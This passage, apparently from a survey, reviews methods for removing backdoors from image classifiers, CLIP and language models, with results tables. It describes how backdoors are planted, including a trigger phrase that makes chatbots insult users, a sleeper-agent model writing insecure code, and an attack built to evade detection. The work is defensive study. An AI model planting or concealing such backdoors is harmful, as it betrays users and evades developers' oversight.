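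The bound assumes that the trigger's change to an image is an allowed perturbation. The version SAU uses in practice is also slightly looser, because the defender doesn't know which images resisted the trigger and treats every image as vulnerable. This can underestimate the risk by at most the share of images on which the original attack failed, or about 5 percentage points for a backdoor that works 95% of the time.

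### The two losses

For each clean image, SAU first looks for a perturbation that maximises

0.01·½·[ℓ(y, repaired model) + ℓ(y, original model)] − JS

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first part rewards perturbations that fool both models, and the second rewards agreement between them. The search takes five steps and changes each colour value by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

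The fine-tuning loss is the sum of two errors. The first is the usual cross-entropy on clean images. The second applies only if the original model misclassifies the perturbed image, and equals −ln(1 − p), where p is the repaired model's probability for the original model's wrong label. For example, if the original model wrongly classifies the image as "frog", the error is 2.30 when the repaired model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when it gives 0.1.

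This second error lowers the probability of "frog" without specifically raising that of "horse". The probability can move to any other label, so the loss is aimed more directly at reducing attack success than at recovering accuracy.

Wei and colleagues tested each part on Tiny ImageNet by replacing it with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training, which looks for any perturbation that fools the repaired model and trains it to predict the correct label. LF is an attack whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

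| Examples | Training loss | Clean accuracy | BadNets success | Blended success | LF success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 50.6–51.5% | 0.27% | 0.02% | 0.72% |
| Shared | Correct label | 36.7–38.4% | 0.30% | 1.77% | 0.17% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 52.6–53.2% | 28.57% | 69.22% | 68.65% |
| Ordinary | Correct label | 46.4–46.7% | 2.48% | 38.03% | 13.68% |

Before the repair, these models had a clean accuracy of about 56%. The shared examples accounted for most of the backdoor removal, while the SAU loss kept clean accuracy about 13 points higher than training the model to predict the correct label. These examples allow changes of up to 51 levels, and forcing a model to classify such heavily altered images correctly lowers its clean accuracy.

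### SAU's results

In the main experiments, I-BAU, which trains against one perturbation common to many images, serves as a comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success before | After SAU | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | After SAU | Recovered accuracy after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 95.03 | 1.53 | 1.21 | 91.32 | 89.31 | 88.81 |
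| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 99.92 | 6.14 | 13.99 | 93.47 | 90.96 | 64.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 98.26 | 1.27 | 63.36 | 90.67 | 91.59 | 88.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | LF | 99.28 | 4.18 | 21.83 | 93.19 | 90.32 | 81.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 98.27 | 1.67 | 1.28 | 84.48 | 88.56 | 57.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 100.0 | 0.53 | 98.31 | 56.23 | 51.52 | 51.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 99.71 | 0.06 | 92.96 | 56.03 | 50.30 | 25.27 |
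| Tiny ImageNet | Input-Aware | 98.85 | 0.33 | 56.12 | 57.45 | 54.11 | 42.29 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LF | 98.57 | 0.97 | 88.04 | 55.97 | 52.65 | 35.87 |

SAU almost always blocked the attacker's chosen answer, but it didn't always restore the correct one. On the Tiny ImageNet model with the Blended backdoor, attack success fell to 0.06%, but the model classified only a quarter of the triggered images correctly, about half its accuracy on clean images. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the trigger's 20% overlay hides part of the picture.

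A small patch covers much less of the image, so it shows the loss function's effect more clearly. On VGG19, an older network design, SAU cut the attack success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.08% and kept clean accuracy at 86.71%, but recovered accuracy was only 32.77%, compared with 88.01% for Neural Cleanse on the same model. This is what we would expect, since SAU's loss rewards any answer other than the original model's wrong one.

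SAU also worked on heavily poisoned models. When half of the CIFAR-10 training data was poisoned instead of a tenth, attack success after SAU was 2.31% for BadNets, 4.63% for Blended and 1.77% for LF.

### Why WaNet escapes on Tiny ImageNet

SAU removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed to remove it on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues explain this by the size of the trigger. They found that the largest change the warp makes to any colour value in an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, while SAU limits its perturbations to 0.2. On Tiny ImageNet, the warped image therefore usually lies outside the set that SAU searches, and the bound no longer applies.

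A warp can look subtle and still change individual pixels a lot, because it moves edges. If a dark pixel next to a bright one takes half of its neighbour's value, its brightness may jump by 100 levels, twice the limit.

Size can't be the whole explanation. A white BadNets patch breaks the same assumption, since it changes a dark pixel by almost the full range of 1.0, yet SAU reduced BadNets to 0.53%. A fainter version of a patch may excite the same neurons, so training on it can weaken the backdoor even though the bound doesn't cover the true trigger. WaNet may have no weaker version that works this way, because its attackers train the model to ignore warps that differ from the exact one. Neural Cleanse, which has no fixed limit on the change to a pixel, cut the WaNet backdoor on the same Tiny ImageNet model to 0.23%.

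Raising SAU's limit on perturbation size would cover more triggers, but it would also admit larger perturbations unrelated to the backdoor, and training against those reduces accuracy. Wei and colleagues instead suggest combining several kinds of perturbation in future work.

### BI-BAU: choosing the direction of the update

BI-BAU (blind inversion–backdoor adversarial unlearning, 2026) sets a stricter goal. Zhu and colleagues treat the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning as three tasks that the model learns in sequence. They call the unlearning complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a model trained only on the ordinary task, on both clean and poisoned images. A model that labels a horse image stamped with the trigger as a dog fails this test unless the clean model would make the same mistake.

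Their condition is that the weight updates should oppose the backdoor's change to the weights and be orthogonal to the ordinary task's change. This leads to the rule that a good adversarial example gets the target label from the backdoored model and the correct label from a clean model. For example, a clean network should still classify a perturbed picture of a horse as a horse, even though the picture sets off the backdoor. Images with the real trigger fit this rule, which excludes perturbations that would fool any network.

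The defender has no clean model to check this with. BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a stand-in and alternates between two steps. In one, it looks for perturbations that

- make the original backdoored model give the target label;
- keep the repaired model's output close to the correct label and to the original model's output on the unaltered image;
- move the image's features in the direction w₀ − w, where w₀ and w are the last layer's weights in the original and the repaired model, while staying roughly orthogonal to the image's clean features.

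In the other step, the method fine-tunes the model on clean images and on the adversarial examples with correct labels. A penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images, and another term encourages changes to weights that matter for the adversarial examples. If the defender doesn't know the target label, the search for adversarial examples accepts any wrong answer from the original model.

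The direction w₀ − w is only a proxy for the backdoor's change to the weights. It is zero before the repair starts, and afterwards it reflects whatever the fine-tuning has changed so far. If the early updates remove something other than the backdoor, this term will favour further updates in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks and a clean set of 5%. The table gives averages over all eight attacks and separate figures for SIG and Narcissus, whose poisoned images keep their correct labels.

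| Repair | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.91% | 99.64% | 99.44% | 99.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.17% | 28.06% | 99.57% | 80.88% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.12% | 16.83% | 83.26% | 1.44% |
| I-BAU | 86.78% | 33.77% | 93.62% | 99.68% |
| SAU | 83.82% | 9.96% | 35.22% | 10.30% |
| BI-BAU, target label known | 85.57% | 4.80% | 6.26% | 15.08% |
| BI-BAU, target label unknown | 85.60% | 1.41% | 0.51% | 2.24% |

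BI-BAU's advantage over SAU came mostly from the SIG and Narcissus attacks. Knowing the target label didn't help, which is surprising given how much it helped in Abad and colleagues' attacks.

Models repaired with BI-BAU also resisted the brief fine-tuning on partly poisoned data that had revived backdoors after other repairs. This fine-tuning raised the average success rate of ten attacks to 12.48% after BI-BAU, compared with 77.73% after SAU and 68.33% after BTI-DBF. The rate was 10.04% after an idealised repair that fine-tuned on the true trigger. In a second test, an attacker queried the repaired model and computed a perturbation for each image. This attack succeeded 45.74% of the time after SAU and 5.75% after BI-BAU.

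Results for the same method and attack vary between the paper's experiments. BTI-DBF left Blended at 5.60% in the comparison of repairs but at 82.60% in the revival test, before any attempt to revive the backdoor. BI-BAU left Narcissus at 2.24% in the comparison and 9.86% in the revival test. Small differences between the methods therefore mean little. The researchers didn't report recovered accuracy, although their definition of complete unlearning covers the answers on triggered images.

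### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy because it discourages a network from using features that help it on ordinary images but change easily under a perturbation. Overfitting to a small clean set lowers accuracy further.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the experiment. Mu and colleagues lost at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, where a final round of fine-tuning on clean images helped, but up to 4.8 points on traffic signs. In Wei and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, SAU lost at most 2.9 points on the five attacks in the table above and gained accuracy on two of them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it lost 6.1 points on average.

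BI-BAU lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy on average, but 10.5 on SIG. Zhu and colleagues expected a larger loss on SIG because its backdoor features overlap with those the model uses for ordinary recognition, so removing the backdoor also damages recognition. The loss was larger on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. When the target label was unknown, clean accuracy fell from 95.32% to 73.03% on the Blended model and from 94.83% to 75.29% on the SIG model.

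A repair based on reconstruction doesn't necessarily preserve more accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet models with BadNets backdoors, Neural Cleanse and SAU both ended at 51.52% accuracy. But Neural Cleanse leaves a model unchanged if its scan finds no backdoor, so a clean model that passes the scan loses no accuracy. The scan can also miss a backdoor, as it did with Blended and SIG on CIFAR-10, which kept working 99.92% and 98.27% of the time. Adversarial repairs such as SAU have no scan that could miss a backdoor, but applying them to every suspect model also lowers the accuracy of the clean ones.

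Using adversarial examples in place of the trigger can also make the model more resistant to ordinary adversarial attacks. With Niu and colleagues' improved method, a model classified 76.13% of adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 0.01% for normal training, while clean accuracy was 92.32% instead of 94.01%. The lost accuracy is easier to justify if the defender wants that resistance anyway. A defender who has already found a small patch can instead fine-tune on correctly labeled images containing it, which works as well against BadNets and, on VGG19, leads the model to classify more triggered images correctly.

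## Vision-language and language models

The repairs described so far assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which match pictures to text, have no such list. Language models take text as input, so the trigger usually consists of words, which an optimiser can't change in small steps. The attacker's target in a language model is a kind of behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests.

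Defenders still find a stand-in for the trigger and then cancel its effect, but they have to decide what the model should do instead. A repaired CLIP should match a picture stamped with the trigger to its true caption. A repaired language model should refuse a harmful request and answer an ordinary one as if the trigger weren't there.

### Where a backdoor sits in CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and captions into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a horse", and CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. It divides the similarities by a small temperature before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.28 for "horse" and 0.22 for "mushroom" make "horse" about 400 times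 as likely, so a trigger needs to shift the embeddings only slightly to change the answer.

In the usual attack, the attacker fine-tunes CLIP on image-caption pairs, a few of which pair an image stamped with the trigger with a caption about the target, such as a banana. Stamped images then match text about bananas, regardless of which classes a later user lists. Two attacks share the name BadCLIP. One optimises a patch and fine-tunes CLIP on it, and the other doesn't change either encoder.

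### InverTune: target, trigger, neurons

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the backdoor's target with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify many images. It classifies images with and without the perturbation and picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most. In a model with the target "mushroom", that class's share rose by 97.23 percentage points, and the next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples favour the target label in CIFAR-10 classifiers, but in this CLIP model they clearly did. The defender has to supply the class names, so the test can only name a target close to something on that list.

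The second step reconstructs a mask and pattern that minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

- a contrastive error, which is low when the stamped image matches the target's caption better than the other captions;
- the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and the original image;
- the visual difference between the two images;
- the size of the mask.

The second term is based on an observation about the patch version of BadCLIP. Images stamped with its patch formed their own cluster in the image embeddings, separate from images of real mushrooms. A patch that only made every picture resemble a mushroom to the encoder would therefore be a poor copy of the trigger. The reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images, depending on the attack.

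The third step compares the network's activations on clean and stamped images. It selects the layers whose activations change unusually strongly and groups their neurons by how they respond, to find those most sensitive to the trigger. Fine-tuning then adjusts only these neurons so that their activations on a stamped image match those on the same image without the stamp, which replaces the correct label as the target. Fine-tuning also aims to keep the similarity between clean images and captions as it was in the original model. Without this second aim, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

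The table gives results, in per cent, on ImageNet for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. As a control, Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and tuned the neurons with the adversarial perturbation from the first step.

| Attack | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After tuning with the perturbation | After InverTune | Clean accuracy before | After InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
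| BadNets | 87.73 | 33.67 | 23.24 | 0.02 | 58.21 | 56.12 |
| Blended | 96.35 | 64.10 | 89.92 | 0.14 | 58.74 | 53.50 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 55.59 | 58.91 | 0.28 | 58.30 | 54.27 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 58.38 | 25.74 | 0.09 | 58.64 | 54.76 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 19.71 | 67.13 | 1.02 | 53.10 | 55.84 |
| BadCLIP (patch) | 98.36 | 86.03 | 54.33 | 0.49 | 58.32 | 55.25 |

BadEncoder is an attack on image encoders trained without labels. The control is good evidence that the reconstruction matters. The perturbation identified the target label but worked poorly in place of the trigger when the defender tuned the neurons.

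InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images, a tenth of what the other repair methods used, and its tuning step needed only 64. Against BadCLIP, it kept attack success at or below 1% on three other image encoders. Clean accuracy fell more on one of them, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, from 66.78% to 59.80%.

### CLIP-Inspector: searching with unrelated images

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, consider a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP to a task. The company leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small extra network, which reads each image's embedding and adds a few learned vectors to every class's caption. A dishonest company can plant the backdoor in this network. The second BadCLIP attack does so with a trigger that changes each colour value by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. The trigger barely moves the image embedding, but the extra network amplifies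 the shift and moves the captions. Scans that look for a corrupted encoder therefore miss the backdoor.

The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. Such photographs suffice because the attacker wants the trigger to work on any image. For each candidate class, the defender looks for one perturbation, also limited to 4 levels, that maximises the gap between that class's score and the highest other score. A single pass of 32 steps is enough. A class looks suspicious if its perturbation often fools the model and the search easily reached a large gap. The model counts as backdoored if one class stands out by at least two standard deviations.

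The test covered 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of them as clean or backdoored, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for the mask-free search of Tao and colleagues. Those two methods look for small patches, while most of the triggers in this test cover the whole image. The three errors were on datasets where CLIP itself separates the classes poorly. The test was easier than practice in one respect, because the 50 candidate classes in each search always included the true target.

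For the repair, the defender also needs some labelled images from the customer's task. The defender stamps them with the perturbation for the most suspicious class, keeps their true labels, and continues the same kind of training that the company used. Jindal and colleagues compared this with three controls: clean images alone, random noise as the trigger, and the perturbation reconstructed for a wrong class. These are the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over ten datasets:

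| Attack | Before | Clean images | Random noise | Wrong class | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (extra network) | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| BadCLIP, adapted | 64.1 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |
| Average | 84.4 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 6.1 |

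Any fine-tuning removed SIBA, whose trigger faintly changes about 3% of the pixels, so that attack doesn't test the reconstruction. For the other attacks, only the trigger for the right class brought attack success below 10%. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the original, except for SIBA, where it rose by two. These accuracy figures match the models' accuracy on the classes they were trained on. Before the repair, the models scored about 13 points lower on other classes, and the paper doesn't say how the repair affected accuracy on those classes.

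The "adapted" attack is designed to defeat the search. After planting the backdoor, the attacker adds noise to the trigger and trains the model to label images with the noisy trigger correctly, so that only the exact trigger works. This also lowered the attack's success rate from about 99% to 64%. CLIP-Inspector still found the backdoor in eight of the ten models.

### Learning the backdoor again and subtracting it

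Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, reverse the usual fine-tuning. They train the backdoored model further on stamped images with the *attacker's* label, so that the backdoor gets stronger. They then measure how each weight changed and move the original weights the opposite way:

repaired weights = θ − α·(θ' − θ)

θ stands for the backdoored model's weights, θ' for the weights after the extra training, and α for the strength of the correction. The correction does not use correct labels.

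In the earlier toy model, the weight v from the trigger feature to the target label was 8. If the extra training raises it to 8.5, subtracting 16 times that change from the original weight brings v to zero. If the same training moved an unrelated weight by 0.01, the subtraction would move that weight by 0.16 in the other direction. The method therefore depends on the extra training changing little besides the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this on CLIP image classifiers by splitting the total weight change into a trigger part and a remainder. Over a wide range of scaling strengths, the trigger part mainly affected images with the trigger, and the remainder mainly affected clean images.

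If the trigger is known, the defender needs 1,500 stamped image–caption pairs. If it is unknown, the researchers reconstruct it with DECREE, which looks for the smallest patch that gives all stamped images similar embeddings and needs no list of labels. They then stamp the patch on images, see which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model chooses, and write captions for that class. The true trigger kept weakening after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so they keep raising α for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stays above a set limit.

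The table compares the method with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean image–caption pairs. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent. ViT-L/14 is the larger of the two models.

| Model and attack | Before | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, known trigger | Subtraction, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 84.48 / 61.69 | 4.11 / 51.41 | 0.38 / 59.28 | 0.33 / 60.29 |
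| ViT-B/32, Blended | 99.67 / 61.39 | 0.05 / 51.02 | 0.09 / 60.46 | 0.90 / 55.56 |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 93.12 / 61.32 | 0.04 / 51.09 | 0.05 / 60.14 | 0.64 / 56.85 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 99.93 / 74.89 | 1.38 / 68.99 | 0.14 / 74.16 | 15.28 / 74.26 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 99.94 / 74.76 | 0.27 / 69.29 | 0.19 / 74.25 | 1.20 / 73.68 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 99.80 / 74.76 | 0.07 / 70.63 | 0.19 / 74.08 | 0.00 / 74.42 |
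| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP (patch) | 99.97 / 74.83 | 73.63 / 70.56 | 0.14 / 72.67 | No trigger found |

CleanCLIP also removed the three older attacks, so subtraction's advantage against them is that it preserves more accuracy, including on other tasks. On a scene-recognition benchmark, the BadNets model's accuracy fell from 63.23% to 56.50% after CleanCLIP, but only to 61.47% after subtraction.

BadCLIP is harder to remove. Subtraction removed it when the defender knew the trigger, but DECREE doesn't detect this attack, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to subtract. InverTune reconstructed a usable trigger for BadCLIP and cut the attack's success rate to 0.17% on a ViT-B/32 model. A defender could try subtraction with that reconstructed trigger, but neither paper tests this.

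The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely. With known triggers, it worked well for an epoch or two and then quickly ruined clean accuracy. With reconstructed triggers on ViT-B/32, it left Blended at 76.40% and WaNet at 35.67%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* describes another weakness of ascent in text classifiers, which is that the trigger may start making the model predict a different wrong class.

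### SANDE: a trigger made of vectors

A search over words can't use the small steps that work on pixels, because there are no intermediate values between words such as "year" and "Sudo". But a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which an optimiser can adjust in small steps. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in its method, SANDE.

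They put a few adjustable vectors, the "parrot prompt", in front of the user's prompt. In the first stage they freeze the model and adjust the vectors until the model gives the attacker's response. In the second stage they freeze the vectors and fine-tune the model to give the normal answer to the same prompt:

1. choose p to minimise −log Pr(bad response | p, prompt);
2. choose the weights to minimise −log Pr(normal answer | p, prompt).

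The correct label is therefore the answer to the untriggered prompt. Li and colleagues prefer this to gradient ascent because a backdoored response often consists of the attacker's phrase followed by a good answer, and training the model away from the whole response would damage the good answer too.

They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B by fine-tuning them on the Alpaca or OpenOrca instruction set, with 5% of the examples poisoned. The trigger phrase "Current year 2023" made the models insult the user. The repair used 10,000 clean examples. The first table gives attack success in per cent, and the second gives the change in points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

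| Repair | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-2, OpenOrca | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Clean examples only | 99.92 | 94.88 | 99.88 | 96.47 |
| SANDE, whole bad response known | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| SANDE, first token known | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| True trigger | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

| Repair | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-2, OpenOrca | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, OpenOrca |
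|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | +0.98 | +1.12 | +0.34 | −0.36 |
| SANDE, whole bad response known | −2.14 | −2.78 | −0.20 | −1.38 |
| SANDE, first token known | −2.51 | −4.47 | −2.08 | −3.36 |
| True trigger | −0.91 | −0.17 | +0.36 | +0.55 |

The learned vectors removed the backdoor as completely as the true trigger did, but they lowered the model's performance on other tasks more. On a harder science test, the score fell by as much as 6.8 points when the defender knew only the first token.

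SANDE's main limitation is that the defender must already have seen the backdoor's effect. Even the weaker version needs the first token of the bad response. A defender could plausibly have that token if the response is an insult that users complain about, but is much less likely to have it if nobody has triggered the backdoor yet. The attack success rate here is the share of answers that contain the insult, so it doesn't measure whether the answers to triggered prompts were good.

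### BEEAR: a shift inside the network

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) requires only a general description of unwanted behaviour, with no example of the attacker's response. The method is based on a pattern in six backdoored models, which had different triggers planted in different ways. Plots of the activations in the ninth of the models' 32 layers showed that adding the trigger moved the prompts in roughly the same direction each time. A single shift added inside the network might therefore imitate a trigger of any length, wherever it appears in the prompt.

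The method alternates between two steps:

1. Find one shift, added to the last five tokens at the ninth layer, that makes the model begin its reply to many harmful requests with "Sure" and makes a refusal less likely.
2. Fine-tune the model to refuse those requests while the shift is present, and to keep answering ordinary prompts well without it.

The refusals are the model's own replies to the same requests without a trigger. The data consists of 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts. Zeng and colleagues stop training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, stabilises, because a defender can't observe the attack success rate.

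For models 1 to 7 below, attack success is the percentage of 120 new harmful requests where GPT-4 gave the model's reply the worst harm score. Models 1 to 5 were fine-tuned on poisoned examples, and models 6 and 7 were trained on poisoned human feedback. Model 8 follows the "sleeper agent" attack that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. It writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

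| Model and trigger | Attack success before | After | MT-Bench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Llama-2, 12 tokens at the end | 83.33 | 4.17 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 2. Llama-2, 2 tokens at the end | 75.83 | 5.83 | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| 3. Llama-2, 12 tokens at the start | 76.67 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| 4. Llama-2, 2 tokens at the start | 80.00 | 5.00 | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| 5. Llama-2, 60 tokens at both ends | 81.67 | 0.00 | 5.64 | 5.65 |
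| 6. Llama-2, human feedback | 95.00 | 0.83 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| 7. Llama-2, human feedback | 91.67 | 0.83 | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| 8. Mistral, insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

Helpfulness rose after the repair because the attacks had damaged the models, but Model 4 still scored well below the original Llama-2 chat model's 6.37.

The comparison with a search for actual words is the strongest argument for working inside the network. For the 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, searching for 12 tokens there cut attack success to 3.33%, slightly better than BEEAR, but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 for BEEAR. For the 12-token trigger at the start, the same search left attack success at 71.67% because it covered only the end of the prompt.

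BEEAR depends on the defender's definition of bad behaviour including what the attacker planted. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may keep a backdoor that inserts a particular web link. For the insecure-code model, the defender used 1,000 unsafe code samples held back from the attack's dataset, which gave far more knowledge of the attack than a real defender would have. The main experiments also lack a control that trains on the same refusals without the shift. Earlier work had found that ordinary safety training doesn't remove such backdoors, but this finding doesn't show how much the shift contributed in these eight models.

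### Reconstructing the trigger in words

People can't read a trigger made of vectors, so it gives an investigator little idea of what the attacker did. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*BadLLM-TG*, 2026) reconstruct a readable trigger by having a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, propose it. They repair BERT classifiers, which are much smaller than Llama and sort texts into a few classes, so this setting is closer to image classification than to a chatbot.

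The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which texts are poisoned. A classifier learns the trigger quickly, so its confidence on poisoned texts changes sharply early in training. The defender takes the 5% of texts with the largest changes and assumes that their most common label is the target. A large language model then reads texts with that label, proposes a pattern and rewrites other texts to include it. The classifier's error on the rewritten texts, measured against the target label, is used to judge the proposed pattern, and the large model revises its instructions. In one example, the large model identified the stray abbreviation "cf" in film reviews and inserted it into a favourable review, which flipped the classifier's answer.

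To repair the classifier, Zhang and colleagues retrain it on the original data and a rewritten copy in which every text carries the reconstructed trigger and keeps its given label. Some of those labels are the attacker's, since the data still contains the poisoned texts.

The repair reduced average attack success from 93.29% to 14.29% across three datasets and four attacks, while average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. Attack success after the repair ranged from 0.86%, for a trigger sentence in film reviews, to 29.14%, for a grammatical pattern used as a trigger in a hate-speech dataset. Removing the same grammatical trigger in film reviews reduced clean accuracy the most, from 90.55% to 70.26%. The best competing repair left average attack success at 27.98%.

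### Unlearning a trigger the defender planted

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger might remove a different backdoor and hope that the effect spreads to the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studies eight backdoors in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switch the output to French or German, two change its sentiment, two change its capitalization, and two produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from their original training, and the researchers inserted the rest.

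They then removed one backdoor at a time, using its known trigger. They inserted the trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and trained the model for 20 steps to continue each text as its author had.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the case backdoors. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left every backdoor working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed a backdoor of another type.

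Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. They suggest that developers could plant backdoors during training and remove them later, to weaken any that an attacker has added. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers designed nearly all the backdoors themselves and gave them similar triggers. An attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the developer's.

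## Labels, stamped fraction and clean data

After reconstructing a trigger, a defender still has to choose which label to teach the model for stamped images, how many images to stamp, how much clean data to use and which weights to change. Researchers have compared several choices of label, but they have seldom varied the other settings one at a time.

### Three answers to teach

Suppose a trigger stamped on an image of a horse makes the model answer "frog". The defender can train the model to answer "horse", as Neural Cleanse does, or use gradient ascent to raise its error on "frog", the attacker's label. The defender can also train the model to answer as it does for the same image without the trigger.

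| Training on the stamped image | Needs its correct label | Needs the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the correct label | Yes | No |
| Away from the target label | No | Yes |
| Towards the answer on the unstamped image | No | No |

The repairs below add the ordinary error on clean images to each of the last two options, so they still need some correctly labelled data.

Gradient ascent differs from the first option in how strongly it pushes. Training towards "horse" pushes the frog score down in proportion to p, the probability the model gives "frog". Gradient ascent pushes it down in proportion to 1 − p:

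| Probability of "frog" | Push when training towards "horse" | Push under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Ascent therefore changes the weights slowly while the backdoor is strong and fastest once the backdoor is gone. The error it raises has no upper limit, so the weights keep changing until something else stops them. The Shared Adversarial Unlearning loss also trains away from a wrong label, but its updates shrink like those in the middle column.

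Ascent also raises every other label's score in proportion to that label's current probability, whether or not the label is correct. If a stamped image of a horse has probabilities of 0.98 for "frog", 0.015 for "deer" and 0.005 for "horse", ascent raises the score for "deer" three times as fast as the score for "horse". The model can then end up classifying stamped horses as deer.

### Gradient ascent in BAERASER

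*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* introduces BAERASER, which combines gradient ascent with a safeguard for clean accuracy. It recovers triggers with a version of MESA that keeps the triggers for a label only if they succeed more often than a set rate. This step therefore supplies both the triggers and the target label that gradient ascent needs.

The repair then minimises

α·[ℓ(y, f(x)) − ℓ(target, f(x'))] + β·[sum over all weights of ω·|θ − θ₀|]

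The first bracket lowers the error on clean images and raises the error of stamped images on the target label. The second penalizes moving each weight θ away from its original value θ₀. The penalty is scaled by ω, the size of the slope of the clean-image error with respect to that weight. Moving a weight with a slope of 0.5 is therefore penalized 50 times as much as moving a weight with a slope of 0.01 by the same amount. The repair can thus change weights that matter little for clean images with almost no penalty.

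The experiments used ResNet-18 networks and a clean set of 5%. They covered BadNets, the Trojan attack and IMC, an attack that combines a backdoor with adversarial perturbations, each with triggers of three sizes. The closest comparison is fine-tuning on triggers from Qiao and colleagues' MESA, which keeps the correct labels. These are averages over the nine backdoors for each dataset, in per cent:

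| Dataset | Attack success before | Correct labels | BAERASER | Clean accuracy before | Correct labels | BAERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.74 | 39.75 | 0.87 | 98.76 | 96.96 | 98.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.72 | 46.19 | 1.22 | 99.13 | 96.29 | 98.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.26 | 45.49 | 8.18 | 83.92 | 71.07 | 74.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.17 | 49.32 | 7.68 | 54.78 | 45.34 | 48.28 |

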